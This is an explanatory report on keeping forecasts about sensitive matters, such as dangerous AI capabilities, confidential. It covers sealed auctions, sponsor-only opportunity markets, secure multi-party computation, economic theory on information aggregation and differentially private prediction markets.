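An auction sets only one price, so nobody can watch it move. But traders can work out the price from the number of contracts they receive. Suppose a trader asked for 200 contracts at 10 cents, 150 at 20 cents, 100 at 30 cents and none at 40. If she receives 100, she knows the price was 30 cents, even if the operator hides her bill. The operator therefore has to hide her purchases too, until the forecast is no longer sensitive. A sponsor that wants fresh forecasts has to repeat the auction, and anyone who learns the price each time can see how it changes.

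The operator is another weak point, because it normally has to read every order. *SoK*, a survey of private trading systems (Arote, Saiz and Kiffer, 2026), describes abuses in dark pools, which are stock-trading venues that hide customers' orders from the rest of the market. US regulators found that some operators, or firms connected with them, had traded on those orders or passed on information about them. The broker ITG had a secret trading desk that used live feeds of its customers' orders.

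Governments have long used sealed auctions to sell bonds and radio spectrum, but there is much less experience of using them for forecasts. Chainlink's *ShadowMarket* describes a prototype from a programming contest that collects traders' encrypted orders on future events and groups them into batches.

### A market that only the sponsor can read

Paradigm's *Opportunity Markets*, an essay the cryptocurrency investment firm published in August 2025, proposes a live market whose price only the sponsor can see. Its main example is a record label looking for unknown musicians. The label opens a market on whether it will sign a particular artist that year, and puts up $25,000 that people can win by betting on the artist early. Scouts who think the artist will succeed buy contracts. The label sees the price rise, investigates, and may sign the artist, in which case the contracts pay out.

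The record label pays for the scheme because nobody else has a reason to bet against thousands of artists they have never heard of. It keeps the price secret so that its rivals can't use the information for free. Paradigm suggests that the sponsor start offering contracts at a price of about 1% and stop at about 30%, because a further rise isn't especially helpful. An agency worried about dangerous AI capabilities could use a similar range, since it would want to know early if a risk had risen from 1% to 30%.

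The sponsor also has to hide each trader's purchases, known as fills, from that trader, because a trader who saw her own fills immediately could work out the price. She could offer to buy one contract for at most 50 cents. If the order went through, she would know that the price was 50 cents or less and could try again at 25 cents. By halving the range each time, she would find the price to the nearest cent in about seven orders, for less than $7.

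Paradigm therefore proposes waiting perhaps two weeks before telling traders which orders went through. After that, the sponsor might publish all prices and positions, or tell traders only about their own. During the wait, a trader who has ordered 1,000 contracts doesn't know whether she owns 1,000 or none. If she hears more good news and orders again, she may end up with twice as many as she wanted.

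Hiding fills for two weeks may leave enough time to sign a band before rivals notice. It would work poorly for a year-long question about AI, because a price from two weeks ago is usually close to today's. A trader could keep sending small orders at different limits, see which had filled when each two-week window ended, and work out the price. An agency would probably have to hide fills until the question closed, which would lock up traders' money for much longer.

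The sponsor's advantage over its own traders is harder to deal with. The sponsor can see the price, controls the decision that settles the contract, and is on the other side of the bets. A label could hint that it was about to sign an artist, sell contracts to excited scouts at 30 cents, and then not sign. An agency could similarly exploit a contract on whether its testers will find a certain capability by December. If the testers finish in October and find nothing, the agency could keep selling contracts to experts who don't know the result. Experts would have to trust the agency not to cheat, even if it never intended to.

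Paradigm admits that the rules of the market can't easily prevent this and relies mostly on reputation. It advises sponsors never to sell actively into their own markets, and to spend any profits on refunds or future markets. Sponsors could also publish all the trades once the market has settled, which would expose cheating but reveal the price history an agency wanted to protect. It would be safer to let an outside auditor see the trades and to have someone other than the sponsor settle the question.

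Developers have built several versions since the essay appeared. ETHGlobal's *Scout* describes one from a programming contest in Buenos Aires. Only the sponsor can see the state of the market, and trading takes place in two-week windows. The software blocks the sponsor from trading, but the sponsor could get around this by opening another account. Traders can bet only on "yes", so someone who thinks the price is too high can't push it down. This makes the price less reliable as a probability, though it could still be useful as an alarm.

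The most advanced version is Bench, or Benchdot Markets, which uses Arcium's network. Companies post jobs, and scouts stake tokens on the candidates they expect to be hired. Solana Compass' *Arcium's Benchdot Markets Goes Live on Solana* (2026) reports that Bench opened to real transactions on 24 August 2026. In an earlier trial, 900 people staked a combined $7.67 million across 12 markets. The trial ran on a test network, where tokens normally have no cash value, so the total doesn't measure how much real money people would risk.

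Unlike Paradigm's proposal, Bench returns the stakes of scouts who back the wrong candidate, so a scout with no information loses little by guessing. According to Arcium's *Opportune Choices*, a promotional page, the market's creator chooses the winning option and can see who staked what. But Solana Compass reports that even the hiring company can't see the stakes while the market is open. If so, the company gets no early warning, which was the main purpose of Paradigm's design. Four Pillars also describes Pythia, a rival project that is closer to a prediction market because scouts lose money when they are wrong. Neither project has yet shown that its hidden stakes predict anything well.

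### Hiding the question

All four designs reveal the question to the forecasters. A sponsor can try to limit what they learn from it by using decoy questions, vaguer wording or separate panels.

The sponsor can mix the real question with decoys, which are questions it doesn't care about. If it adds nine that look equally plausible, somebody who obtains the list has a one-in-ten chance of picking the real one. However, the sponsor has to pay for all ten, which would raise the cost of the sealed poll described earlier from about $28,600 to $286,000. The decoys also have to be believable routes to serious harm, or experts will recognize them as decoys, and a leaked list of ten believable routes may be more useful to an attacker than a single question. The sponsor would also have to treat all ten alike afterwards, because asking for updates on only one would reveal which was real.

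A simpler method is to ask vaguer questions. The sponsor could ask whether an AI system will substantially help with at least one of five kinds of attack, rather than asking about each. If each kind has a 10% chance and they are independent, the answer should be about 41%. The experts never write down which kinds are most likely, so nobody can leak a ranking, but the sponsor has no ranking to help it decide where to spend its money. Vague questions also cause more arguments about whether the event has happened.

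The sponsor could instead divide the question among panels that don't know about one another. One panel might estimate the chance that a system with some general ability exists by a certain date, and another the chance that its safeguards would fail if it did. A third could estimate the chance that somebody would then try to misuse it. The sponsor multiplies the answers, so estimates of 40%, 30% and 25% give a forecast of 3%. No panel sees the result or the whole question. But errors multiply too, so if each panel's estimate is a fifth too high, the combined forecast is 73% too high. The sponsor also can't score the second panel unless the system is built.

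A sponsor could hide a ranking by giving each panel only a few of the items, plus one harmless question that all the panels answer. If one panel gives much higher answers than the others to the shared question, the sponsor can adjust for that when comparing their other answers.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of decoys or divided questions in forecasting. Scout does hide the question from people who see only the public ledger, by sending the ledger a hash instead of the text. A hash is a code computed from a text, and in practice nobody can turn it back into the text. Traders still need to read the question. People who see only the ledger could also guess likely wordings, compute the hash of each and look for a match.

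### Combining answers that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation can give a sponsor the combined forecast without letting the sponsor see who answered what. It divides the work among several computers, none of which ever holds any forecaster's complete answer.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe again report 10%, 30% and 60%. Each splits her or his number into three random-looking parts and sends one part to each of three computers:

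| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 512 | −340 | −162 | 10 |
| Ben | −205 | 611 | −376 | 30 |
| Chloe | 77 | −128 | 111 | 60 |
| Total | 384 | 143 | −427 | 100 |

Each computer adds up its own column and sends only the total to the sponsor. The three totals add up to 100, so the average forecast is 33.3%. The first computer receives 512 from Ana, which reveals nothing about her answer because she chose that part at random. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large fixed number, so that even the sizes of the parts give no clues. The computers' owners could recover Ana's answer only if all three shared the parts she sent them.

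The same method works for extremizing. If the experts submit log-odds instead of percentages, the sponsor needs only their sum, plus the starting estimate and k. Clearing an auction is more complicated because the computers have to compare numbers as well as add them, but it has worked in practice. *Secure MPC goes live* describes the Danish sugar beet auction of January 2008 as the first large-scale practical use of the technique. According to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008), three PCs found the price from some 2,400 bids without decrypting them. The system then revealed only the price and the list of buyers and sellers. The farmers had reason to want their bids kept secret, since a bid gives some idea of how profitable a farm is, and they all sold to the same sugar company.

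Sealed hardware is a simpler alternative. Part of a computer chip runs the program in isolation, so that the machine's owner can't read the data. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) presents an auction in which bidders send encrypted bids, the isolated program picks the winner, and the chip signs the result to show which program produced it. Sealed hardware can run ordinary software, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the data.

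Arote and colleagues reviewed 22 families of private trading systems and concluded that these techniques shift the need for trust rather than remove it. With secure computation, participants must trust the computers' owners not to collude. Four operators currently run Arcium's network, according to FinTech Global's *Arcium ecosystem surpasses $7.5m with Bench and Crafts*. A forecasting sponsor could ask a university, an auditor and an association of AI companies to run one computer each, since they would be unlikely to conspire. The claims of individual systems also need checking, since other researchers found that Renegade, one of the 22, didn't provide all the privacy it promised.

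Payments can reveal an expert's forecast to the sponsor. If the event happens and the sponsor pays an expert $360 under the $1,000 rule, it can calculate that her Brier score was 0.64 and that she reported 20%. The computers would therefore also have to calculate the payments, and a third party would have to distribute the money, so that the sponsor saw only the total.

Hiding individual answers also makes it harder to combine them well. The analyst can't spot a typing error or ask an expert why she reported 50% when everyone else reported 9.5%. The sponsor can still allow for shared evidence if it groups the experts beforehand by what they have seen. Suppose three of the five experts saw the same test result and the other two each saw a different one. The computers could average the first three experts' answers, treat the average as one piece of evidence, and combine it with the other two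 answers. The odds would double three times instead of five, and the forecast would be 30%.

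## What economic theory predicts when traders cannot see the price

Hiding the price changes what experts do as well as what outsiders learn. Experts who can't see one another's forecasts can't copy them, so they have more reason to do their own research. But they also can't correct one another or build on what others have found. Economists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly in models of stock markets and auctions.

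### Why a perfect price would leave nobody paid to do research

The standard account of free-riding on prices comes from Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Their traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return u has two parts:

u = θ + ε

Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who pay are "informed", and everyone else must rely on the price alone.

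Informed traders buy more when θ is high, which pushes the price up, so uninformed traders can infer something about θ from the price. They can't infer it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and they can't observe it. A high price may mean good news, or it may mean that little of the asset is for sale. In the model, seeing the price is exactly as useful as seeing

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄)

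Here λ is the share of traders who are informed, a measures how much traders dislike risk, σ² is the variance of ε, x is the supply per trader and x̄ is its average. The second term is noise, which shrinks as λ grows because informed traders then do more of the trading.

Traders pay for research until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off. If the informed were doing better, more people would pay to join them. Their advantage would then fall, partly because the price would give away more of what they knew and partly because fewer uninformed people would be left to profit from. The two groups do equally well when

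e^(ac) × √(Var(u | θ) / Var(u | w)) = 1

The first factor grows with the cost of research. The second measures how much uncertainty remains for someone who knows θ, relative to someone who knows only the price. It is below 1 whenever research is more informative than the price.

If θ and ε are equally variable and ac is 0.1, the price reflects 78% of the variation in θ. If research costs twice as much, the figure falls to 51%, and at about three and a half times the original cost nobody does any research. The amount of noise in supply doesn't change these figures, because more noise makes research more profitable, which draws in exactly enough extra informed traders to cancel it. In one version of the example, doubling the typical swing in supply raises the share of informed traders from about 19% to 38%.

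If supply doesn't vary at all and any trader is informed, the price reveals θ exactly. Each informed trader would then do better to stop paying for research and look at the price. But if they all stop, the price reveals nothing, and somebody could profit by doing research again. Grossman and Stiglitz proved that no equilibrium exists in this case unless research is too expensive to be worth doing even when the price reveals nothing. They also found that trade almost stops as the noise gets very small, because hardly anyone disagrees about what the asset is worth.

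This argument assumes that each trader takes the price as given, so she expects it to stay just as accurate if she stops doing research. That is reasonable in a market with millions of traders but doubtful on a panel of thirty, where one expert's findings may supply much of the information in the price. *Equilibrium, Price Formation, and the Value of Private Information* (Jackson, 1991) showed that costly research and a fully revealing price can coexist when traders account for their own effect on the price. In an auction model from *Rational Expectations, Information Acquisition, and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom, 1981), bidders pay for information before bidding, and the resulting price is also fully revealing. A small market with visible prices therefore need not collapse. But Milgrom found that prices are fully revealing only in exceptional cases, and an expert who can read a colleague's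 findings from the price still has less reason to look for her own.

### How sealing forecasts encourages research

Suppose an event has even odds, and each expert can run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. The tests are independent of one another. The sponsor pays each expert $1,000 multiplied by one minus her Brier score, as in the sealed poll described earlier.

An expert who runs no test reports 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. If she runs the test, she reports 80% or 20%, and her expected score falls to 0.16. The improvement of 0.090 is worth $90 to her. But if she can see the result of another expert's equally good test, her own is worth less. The two results agree 68% of the time, in which case she reports about 94% or 6%. When they disagree, she reports 50%. Her expected score across both cases is 0.118, only 0.042 better than if she had copied the other expert's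 forecast.

If the test costs $50, she runs it when forecasts are sealed, because it earns her an extra $90. When forecasts are open, she runs it only if she is the first to forecast, because a second test would earn her only $42. This is true both in an open poll, where she can copy the first forecast, and in a market that pays her only for improving the price.

Further tests continue to improve the combined forecast, but by less and less:

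| Tests combined correctly | Expected Brier score | Improvement from the last test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | |
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.017 |

With five experts, an open poll therefore produces one test and an expected score of 0.16. The sponsor still pays each expert about $840, although four of them only copied. A sealed poll costs the same and produces five tests. If the sponsor combines the answers correctly, the expected score is 0.048. Even a plain average scores about 0.114, which is better than the open poll.

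The sponsor could instead keep forecasts open and pay more. With a payment of $1,200 rather than $1,000, the second test would be worth $51 and the second expert would run it. A third expert would be harder to persuade. If the first two tests agreed and the price stood at 94%, a third test would improve the expected score by only 0.006, or about $7. The sponsor would have to pay more than $8,000 per expert to make the third test worth $50.

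The benefit of sealing depends on the experts having different tests to run. If all five would run the same one, the sponsor would pay five times for a single piece of information. Sealing also doesn't help much with rare events. When the starting probability is 5%, a test that is right 80% of the time improves the expected Brier score by only about 0.005, because even a positive result raises the forecast only to 17%. At $1,000 per expert, that improvement is worth less than $5, so no expert would spend $50 on the test whether forecasts were open or sealed. The sponsor would have to raise the payment to about $11,000 per expert or pay for the test directly.

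### What experts lose when they can't build on one another's forecasts

Sealing the price harms the forecast much more when each expert holds a different part of the answer. Suppose a developer will release a system this year only if its engineers have fixed a fault and its board has approved the launch. Each condition has a 50% chance of being met, independently of the other, so the starting forecast is 25%. One expert knows whether the engineers have fixed the fault, and another knows what the board decided.

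If both conditions hold and the experts trade in turn, the first expert raises the price from 25% to 50%. The second sees the rise, infers that the fault is fixed, and raises the price to 100%. In a sealed poll, each expert knows that one condition holds but not whether the other does, so each reports 50%.

| | Price after both trade | Average of the sealed reports |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 100% | 50% |
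| Only one holds | 0% | 25% |
| Neither holds | 0% | 0% |

The average has an expected Brier score of 0.094, while the open price is always right. Extremizing the average reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Each report of 50% triples the initial odds of 1 to 3, so treating two such reports as independent evidence multiplies those odds by nine and gives 75%. A sponsor who knows that a release requires both conditions can do better. From two reports of 50%, the sponsor can infer that both conditions hold, and from one report of 0%, that there will be no release.

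A sponsor will rarely know the structure of a real question this well. The sponsor could have an analyst work out the structure from the experts' lists of evidence, but the forecast would then depend on the analyst's skill, and the lists would be far more sensitive than a set of percentages.

In this example, hiding the price also discourages research. Suppose the first expert already knows that the fault is fixed, and the second must spend $100 to learn the board's decision. Under the same payment rule, knowing the decision is worth $62.50 to her in a sealed poll, so she doesn't pay to learn it. If she can see that the forecast has risen to 50%, knowing the decision is worth $250, because it will settle the question.

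### Whether traders reveal information early or late

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) explains the difference between the two examples in general terms. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The paper uses the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a glance at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together and neither is much use alone.

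The independent tests are substitutes, since the first is worth $90 and the second $42, so a trader who has run one wants to trade before anyone else does. The facts about the fault and the board are complements. In a market that pays for improvements on the same scale, the trader who reveals the first fact expects to earn $62.50, and the trader who reveals the second expects $125. If the trader who knows about the fault has a turn before her colleague and another after, she should skip her first turn and wait for him to reveal what the board decided.

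Chen and Waggoner proved that, under strict versions of these definitions, traders whose information is substitutes always reveal it as early as they can, while traders whose information is complements wait as long as they can. With complements, an open market could therefore show nothing unusual for months and then move sharply just before it closed. Its final price might be very accurate, but it would give poor early warning. The sponsor can't reliably fix this by changing the payment formula, because Chen and Waggoner also found that for some kinds of information, no scoring rule makes the pieces substitutes.

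On her last turn, a trader has nothing left to gain by misleading anyone. If every expert has exactly one turn, all of them report honestly, and the example of the fault and the board works as described. But an expert who hears news after her turn can't use it. A sealed poll with a deadline also removes the reason to wait for other experts' forecasts, since nobody will see them. Experts may still wait in the hope of outside news, but the sponsor can address this by asking them again later.

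### When open trading pools everything traders know

The price can end up reflecting everything traders know even if they delay and bluff along the way. In one model from *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012), a few traders take turns revising a public forecast, as in Hanson's market maker, as many times as they like before trading closes. Ostrovsky proved that if the contract is "separable", then in every equilibrium the price approaches the value the traders would agree on if they pooled their information.

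Roughly, a contract is separable if, whenever its value is still in doubt, at least one trader may have information that would lead her to change the price. If the price of such a contract stopped moving at a wrong value, some trader could expect to profit by correcting it, and with endless chances to trade, she would eventually do so. A contract that pays only when one particular combination of facts holds is always separable, so the contract in the release example is separable.

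A small change to the example stops the market from combining what the experts know. Suppose the event happens exactly when the two facts match, so that either the fault is fixed and the board said yes, or neither is true. An expert who learns only that the fault is fixed still puts the chance at 50%, because the outcome now depends on the board. An expert who learns only that the board said yes also puts it at 50%, because the outcome depends on the fault. Neither has a reason to move the price from 50%, although together they know the answer. A sealed poll does no better, because both experts report 50% whatever they have learned. The sponsor can find out the answer only by asking the experts for the facts themselves.

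Perfectly balanced cases like this are probably rare. But *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) points out that small changes in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable. In its model, traders can buy more information in every period, and nearly all contracts pool information once the extra information is cheap enough. The improvement comes suddenly when the cost falls below a threshold, so a modest subsidy for research could make a large difference or none at all.

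Ostrovsky's result also requires traders who can assign a single probability to every event. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that it can fail when some traders have only vague beliefs and dislike acting on them. An expert who thinks the chance is somewhere between 20% and 60% may see no reason to buy at 30% or to sell at 50%. The price can then stay near where the sponsor first set it. This is a serious worry for questions about AI capabilities that nobody has yet observed, because an expert's most honest answer is often a range.

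People can also read too much into a visible price. *Prediction Markets and Law* (Allensworth, 2009) describes a market on who would be nominated to the US Supreme Court. Hours before the announcement, contracts on Judge Edith Clement sold for 80 cents on the dollar. The president chose John Roberts, whom traders had largely ignored until about two hours earlier. Many people had said it would be Clement only because others were saying so. Hiding the price would have removed one source of this error, but not the press reports that started it.

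Allensworth argues that prediction markets do worst where officials most need them: when the event is secret, when little is known about its likelihood, or when it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. A question about a dangerous capability may fit all three. The objection also applies to sealed forecasts, since no procedure can collect knowledge that the participants don't have.

### Why somebody has to pay for the trading

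The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, implies that experts who all want to make money won't trade with one another unless somebody subsidises them. The theorem applies to rational traders who start from the same beliefs and have no reason to trade except their private information.

Suppose two experts have each run one of the 80% tests on an event with even odds. Ana's result was positive, so on her own evidence the contract is worth 80 cents, and she offers to buy it for 70. Ben will accept only if his result was negative, in which case the two results cancel out, the contract is worth 50 cents, and Ana has overpaid by 20. To avoid that loss, she would have to cut her offer to 50 cents. But Ben can infer from any offer that her result was positive. If his was negative, he also values the contract at 50 cents, so neither of them gains from trading.

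Public exchanges avoid this problem because many of their customers enjoy gambling or want to insure against a loss. Informed traders can profit from these customers' bets, as they can from the random supply in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. A confidential panel of specialists has no such customers, so its members' profits have to come from the market maker's subsidy. A sponsor who hides the price still has to pay this subsidy, and may have to pay more. When the price is hidden, an expert who offers to buy at up to 60 cents gets her contract only if the price is 60 cents or less, which is more likely when other traders have seen evidence that the contract is worth less. She will lower her limit to allow for that, unless the subsidy is large enough to cover the risk.

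### How close sealed bids can come to the truth

Bidders in sealed auctions face the same risk, and economists have shown that the resulting price can still be very accurate. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions*, Robert Wilson (2021) recalls seeing this risk in auctions of offshore oil leases. Each company had only a rough estimate of how much oil a tract held. The company with the highest estimate tended to win, and its estimate was probably too high, which is known as the winner's curse. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their estimates.

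In 1977 Wilson showed that when a single item worth the same to everyone is auctioned, and each bidder has an independent estimate of its value, the sale price converges on the true value as the number of bidders grows. This happens even though nobody sees a price before bidding. In his lecture he calls the argument awkward, because the range of possible estimates had to rise and fall with the true value. For example, if estimates are spread evenly between zero and the true value, a very high estimate is almost proof of a high value, and the highest of thirty estimates will on average be 97% of the true value.

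*A Convergence Theorem for Competitive Bidding with Differential Information* (Milgrom, 1979) identifies the exact condition on bidders' information for the winning bid to approach the true value as the number of bidders grows. Roughly, some evidence must be overwhelmingly more likely when the value is high than when it is low. Evidence about AI is seldom this conclusive. If thirty experts each run a test that is right 80% of the time, at least one will almost certainly get a positive result even if the event isn't going to happen, so the most optimistic bid would look the same whether or not it is.

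*The Loser's Curse and Information Aggregation in Common Value Auctions* (Pesendorfer and Swinkels, 1997) avoids this requirement by considering auctions of many identical items. Each bidder wants one, the highest bidders win, and they all pay the highest losing bid. The price approaches the true value if and only if the number of winners and the number of losers both grow without limit. The bidder who sets the price is then no longer an extreme optimist. If half the bidders win, for instance, her estimate is in the middle of the group, which is a good guide to the true value when the group is large.

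An example adapted from *Information Aggregation in Auctions with an Unknown Number of Bidders* (Harstad, Pekeč and Tsetlin, 2005), with values in dollars, shows how bidders make the adjustment. Their estimates are spread evenly from $50 below the true value to $50 above it. If a quarter of the bidders will win, the bidder on the borderline between winning and losing has an estimate about $25 too high. Everyone therefore bids $25 less than their estimate, and the price is about equal to the true value.

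The bidders have to know what share of them will win. If they think a quarter and an eighth are equally likely, they subtract about $33, and the price ends up roughly $8 too low if the share is a quarter or $4 too high if it is an eighth, however many people take part. A sponsor that keeps the size of its panel secret would create this error. Harstad and colleagues suggest promising in advance to sell to a fixed proportion of bidders, which would remedy this without revealing how many there are.

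In a prediction market, participants sell as well as buy. Reny and Perry (2006), in *Toward a Strategic Foundation for Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, studied a sealed auction with many buyers and sellers, much like the call auction described earlier. They proved that with enough buyers and sellers, and small enough steps between permitted prices, there is an equilibrium in which the price reveals almost everything the traders know. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody trades. Their proof requires each trader to value the item at least slightly for personal reasons, so it does not cover a contract that is worth the same to everybody. A contract that pays $1 if an AI system passes a test is normally worth the same to everybody, and the no-trade theorem applies to it.

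A panel of thirty experts falls short of these conditions in several ways, starting with its small size. In the dollar example, if half the bidders win, the price typically misses the true value by about $9 with thirty bidders and about 90 cents with 3,000. A plain average of the thirty estimates would miss by only about $5, so in this example the sponsor would do better with a poll than an auction.

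Most of the auction results also assume that bidders have independent evidence of the same quality. Experts on AI probably share much of their evidence, and the few who have worked with unreleased models know more than the rest. According to *Strategic Foundations of Efficient Rational Expectations*, by Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, even very large auctions reach the fully informed outcome only under a condition that limits how different the traders can be.

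Finally, most of these results assume that information is free. Jackson (1998), in *Efficiency and Information Aggregation in Auctions with Costly Information*, studied sealed auctions in which bidders have to pay for information and all the winners pay the same price. He proved that if an item is worth between $0 and $1, research costs c, and any bidder is willing to do it, the price will be wrong by more than c/2 with a probability of at least c/(2 − c). When research costs 20 cents per contract, the price has at least an 11% chance of being off by more than 10 cents. When it costs 5 cents, the price has at least a 2.6% chance of being off by more than 2.5 cents. These errors are small, but they remain however many bidders take part.

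The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox returns even though nobody has seen a price. A bidder who has done no research can enter a very high bid, win for certain, and pay the same price as everyone else. If that price is accurate, she breaks even without spending anything on research, so nobody has a reason to pay for research. Sealed bids keep her from seeing what others found, but she still trades at a price that reflects it. In a sealed poll she can't benefit from others' research this way, because the sponsor scores her only on the probability she wrote down.

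## Adding noise to prices to protect the people who trade

Cummings and colleagues suggest that employees' reluctance to bet against their own teams could make a company's internal market too optimistic, and earlier research found that Google's was. Adding random noise to what the market publishes can hide each person's bet. But the noise is very expensive for a panel of a few dozen or even a hundred experts.

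### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that what a system publishes barely depends on any one person's input. Let D be the full list of bets, and D′ the same list with one person's bet changed. A procedure M that turns bets into published results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

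A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee of privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, and it is zero in the examples below. When ε is 1, no result is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely under one bet as under the other.

Suppose an employee of an AI company bets that a dangerous capability is close. Before looking at the market, her manager thinks there is a 10% chance that she bet this way and a 90% chance that she bet the other way. If ε is 1, nothing the market publishes can justify raising his 10% above 23%. The limit is 11% if ε is 0.1 and 69% if ε is 3. Researchers have not agreed on a good value, but Cummings and colleagues think 1 may be acceptable in practice, because the employee could still plausibly deny having made the bet.

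The guarantee limits only what her own bet reveals. If the price rises to 80%, the manager may conclude that everyone who works with the new model is worried, including her. He could conclude this even if she had never traded. The protection also weakens over multiple bets. Ten bets with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 10, which is almost no protection. Five colleagues who all bet the same way have a combined ε of 5, so the manager's suspicion of the whole group could rise from 10% to 94%.

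### A wagering pool with random payments

To stop participants in a wagering pool from working out one another's reports, Cummings and colleagues replace the pool's average score with a random substitute. Each participant's score is one minus her Brier score. For each participant, the operator draws a number that is either 1 or −e^(−ε), and a better score makes a 1 more likely. When ε is 1, a perfect score produces a 1 about 73% of the time and the worst possible score about 27% of the time, so a draw reveals little about the score behind it. The operator then averages the draws, weighted by wager, and pays

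profit = wager × ((1 − e^(−ε)) × own score − average draw)

When ε is 1, expected profits are 63% of those in the ordinary pool, and participants still expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

Actual profits can be very different from expected ones. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe reported 10%, 30% and 60% on an event that then happened. Chloe now expects to make $31 instead of $49. But there is a 12% chance that all three draws are 1, in which case she loses $94 even though she made the best forecast. There is also an 11% chance that none of the draws is 1, in which case Chloe makes $180, even Ana makes $49, and the operator has to provide $298 to pay everyone.

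A larger pool reduces the effect of luck, but not enough for rare events. Suppose thirty experts wager $1,000 each on an unlikely event that doesn't happen. Someone who reported 2% earns $1.33 more than someone who reported 5%, while the random draws typically move everyone's payment up or down by about $111. An expert who cared only about her average gain would ignore this variation, but many experts would see the wager as a lottery.

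The pool also doesn't hide the size of each wager, and a large wager suggests a strong opinion. Cummings and colleagues considered extending the method to hide wagers. If thirty participants could each wager between $100 and $1,000, the simplest extension would cut expected profits to about 0.3% of those in the ordinary pool.

### Why a noisy running price loses money

A running price is harder to protect than a single round of payments, because every trade moves it. A market maker can keep the true total of trades secret and set the price from a noisy version of it. Cummings and colleagues proved that such a market maker cannot both cap its losses and keep a useful privacy guarantee as trades accumulate.

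Their proof considers one trader who picks a target price, say 50 cents. Whenever the noise leaves the price below 50 cents, she buys until it returns to 50 cents, and whenever the price is above 50 cents, she sells. If the true chance of the event is 50%, she makes money on average from every trade, at the market maker's expense. Since the market maker's average loss is taken over both possible outcomes, it must lose at least that much in one of them.

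The market maker can cap its losses only if the noise seldom moves the price far from the trader's target. But then her trades are easy to see. If the price reliably stays near 50 cents after she pushes it there, it will also stay near 55 cents when she pushes it to 55. To hide the difference, the noise must move the price well away from her target at least 1/(1 + e^ε) of the time, or 27% when ε is 1. She profits each time this happens, so the market maker's losses grow without limit.

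The market maker can keep its losses capped only by letting e^ε grow faster than the number of trades. If e^ε merely equalled the number of trades, the manager's 10% suspicion could rise to 92% after 100 trades. A market maker with capped losses could not maintain even that weak guarantee indefinitely.

The theorem assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the latest trade, as in the standard methods. Cummings and colleagues suggested two ways around the theorem. A minimum trade size would stop the trader from making tiny corrections, but in their preliminary simulations she could still make unlimited profits by trading one contract at a time. A fee on each trade looked more promising, although they warned that a large fee would drive away people with real information.

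### A fee that pays for the noise

The fee builds on a 2015 design from *A Market Framework for Eliciting Private Data*, by Waggoner, Frongillo and Abernethy, who believed it was the first private prediction market. Their main problem was publishing a running total many times without making it too noisy to use. If the operator adds fresh noise to every published total, each total needs a lot of noise to hide any one trade, because the first of 100 trades appears in all 100 totals. If the operator instead adds noise to each trade once, the last total contains 100 pieces of noise.

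They used a compromise called the binary tree method. The operator divides the trades into blocks and draws noise once for each block. To publish the total after 13 trades, it adds the noisy totals for trades 1 to 8, trades 9 to 12, and trade 13. It reuses the noisy total for trades 1 to 8 in every published total from the 8th to the 15th. With 100 trades, no trade appears in more than seven blocks, and no published total combines more than seven blocks.

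This market still had no cap on its losses. Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner added one in *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* by charging a fee on every trade equal to the largest error they allowed in the published price. If noise may shift the price of a $1 contract by up to 5 cents, the fee is 5 cents. Traders pay before they see the next noise, so on average the fee cancels what they could make by betting against the noise.

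The fee also discourages useful trades. An expert has no reason to trade unless she thinks the price is wrong by more than 5 points, and the proof guarantees her a profit only when the gap is at least 10. This is a serious problem for rare events. If the market opens at 5%, an expert who is certain that the event won't happen can make only 5 cents by selling a contract, all of which goes to the fee, so nobody has a reason to correct the price downwards.

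The cap still depended on the number of traders, which the operator had to know in advance. Frongillo and Waggoner therefore let the market grow in stages. When the first stage reaches its limit of traders, a new market opens at the last published price with room for four times as many. Only a limited number of people can profit from correcting a price, and any traders beyond that number are mostly disagreeing with one another. Their fees build up a surplus, which pays for the next stage.

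*The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (Nakamura, 2026) finds a similar cost in models of ordinary financial markets. If a market maker sees only a noisy version of the trades but has to settle the real ones, it loses money to traders on average, even when it sets the best price it can, and needs a fee to break even. In one model, the price is exactly as informative as it would be without the noise, because an insider whose trades are obscured by the noise trades more heavily. A private prediction market can't count on this because it has to limit how much each person trades.

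### What the formula allows for 100 traders

The price has to respond slowly to trades, or the noise would swing it too far. Price sensitivity, λ, is the most that one contract can move the price. Using a result from the 2015 paper, Frongillo and Waggoner give a safe value, which for a market in a single contract is

λ = αε / (4√2 × ⌈log₂ T⌉ × ln(2T/γ))

Here α is the largest allowed error, γ is the chance that the error exceeds α at any point, T is the maximum number of traders, and the brackets mean rounding up.

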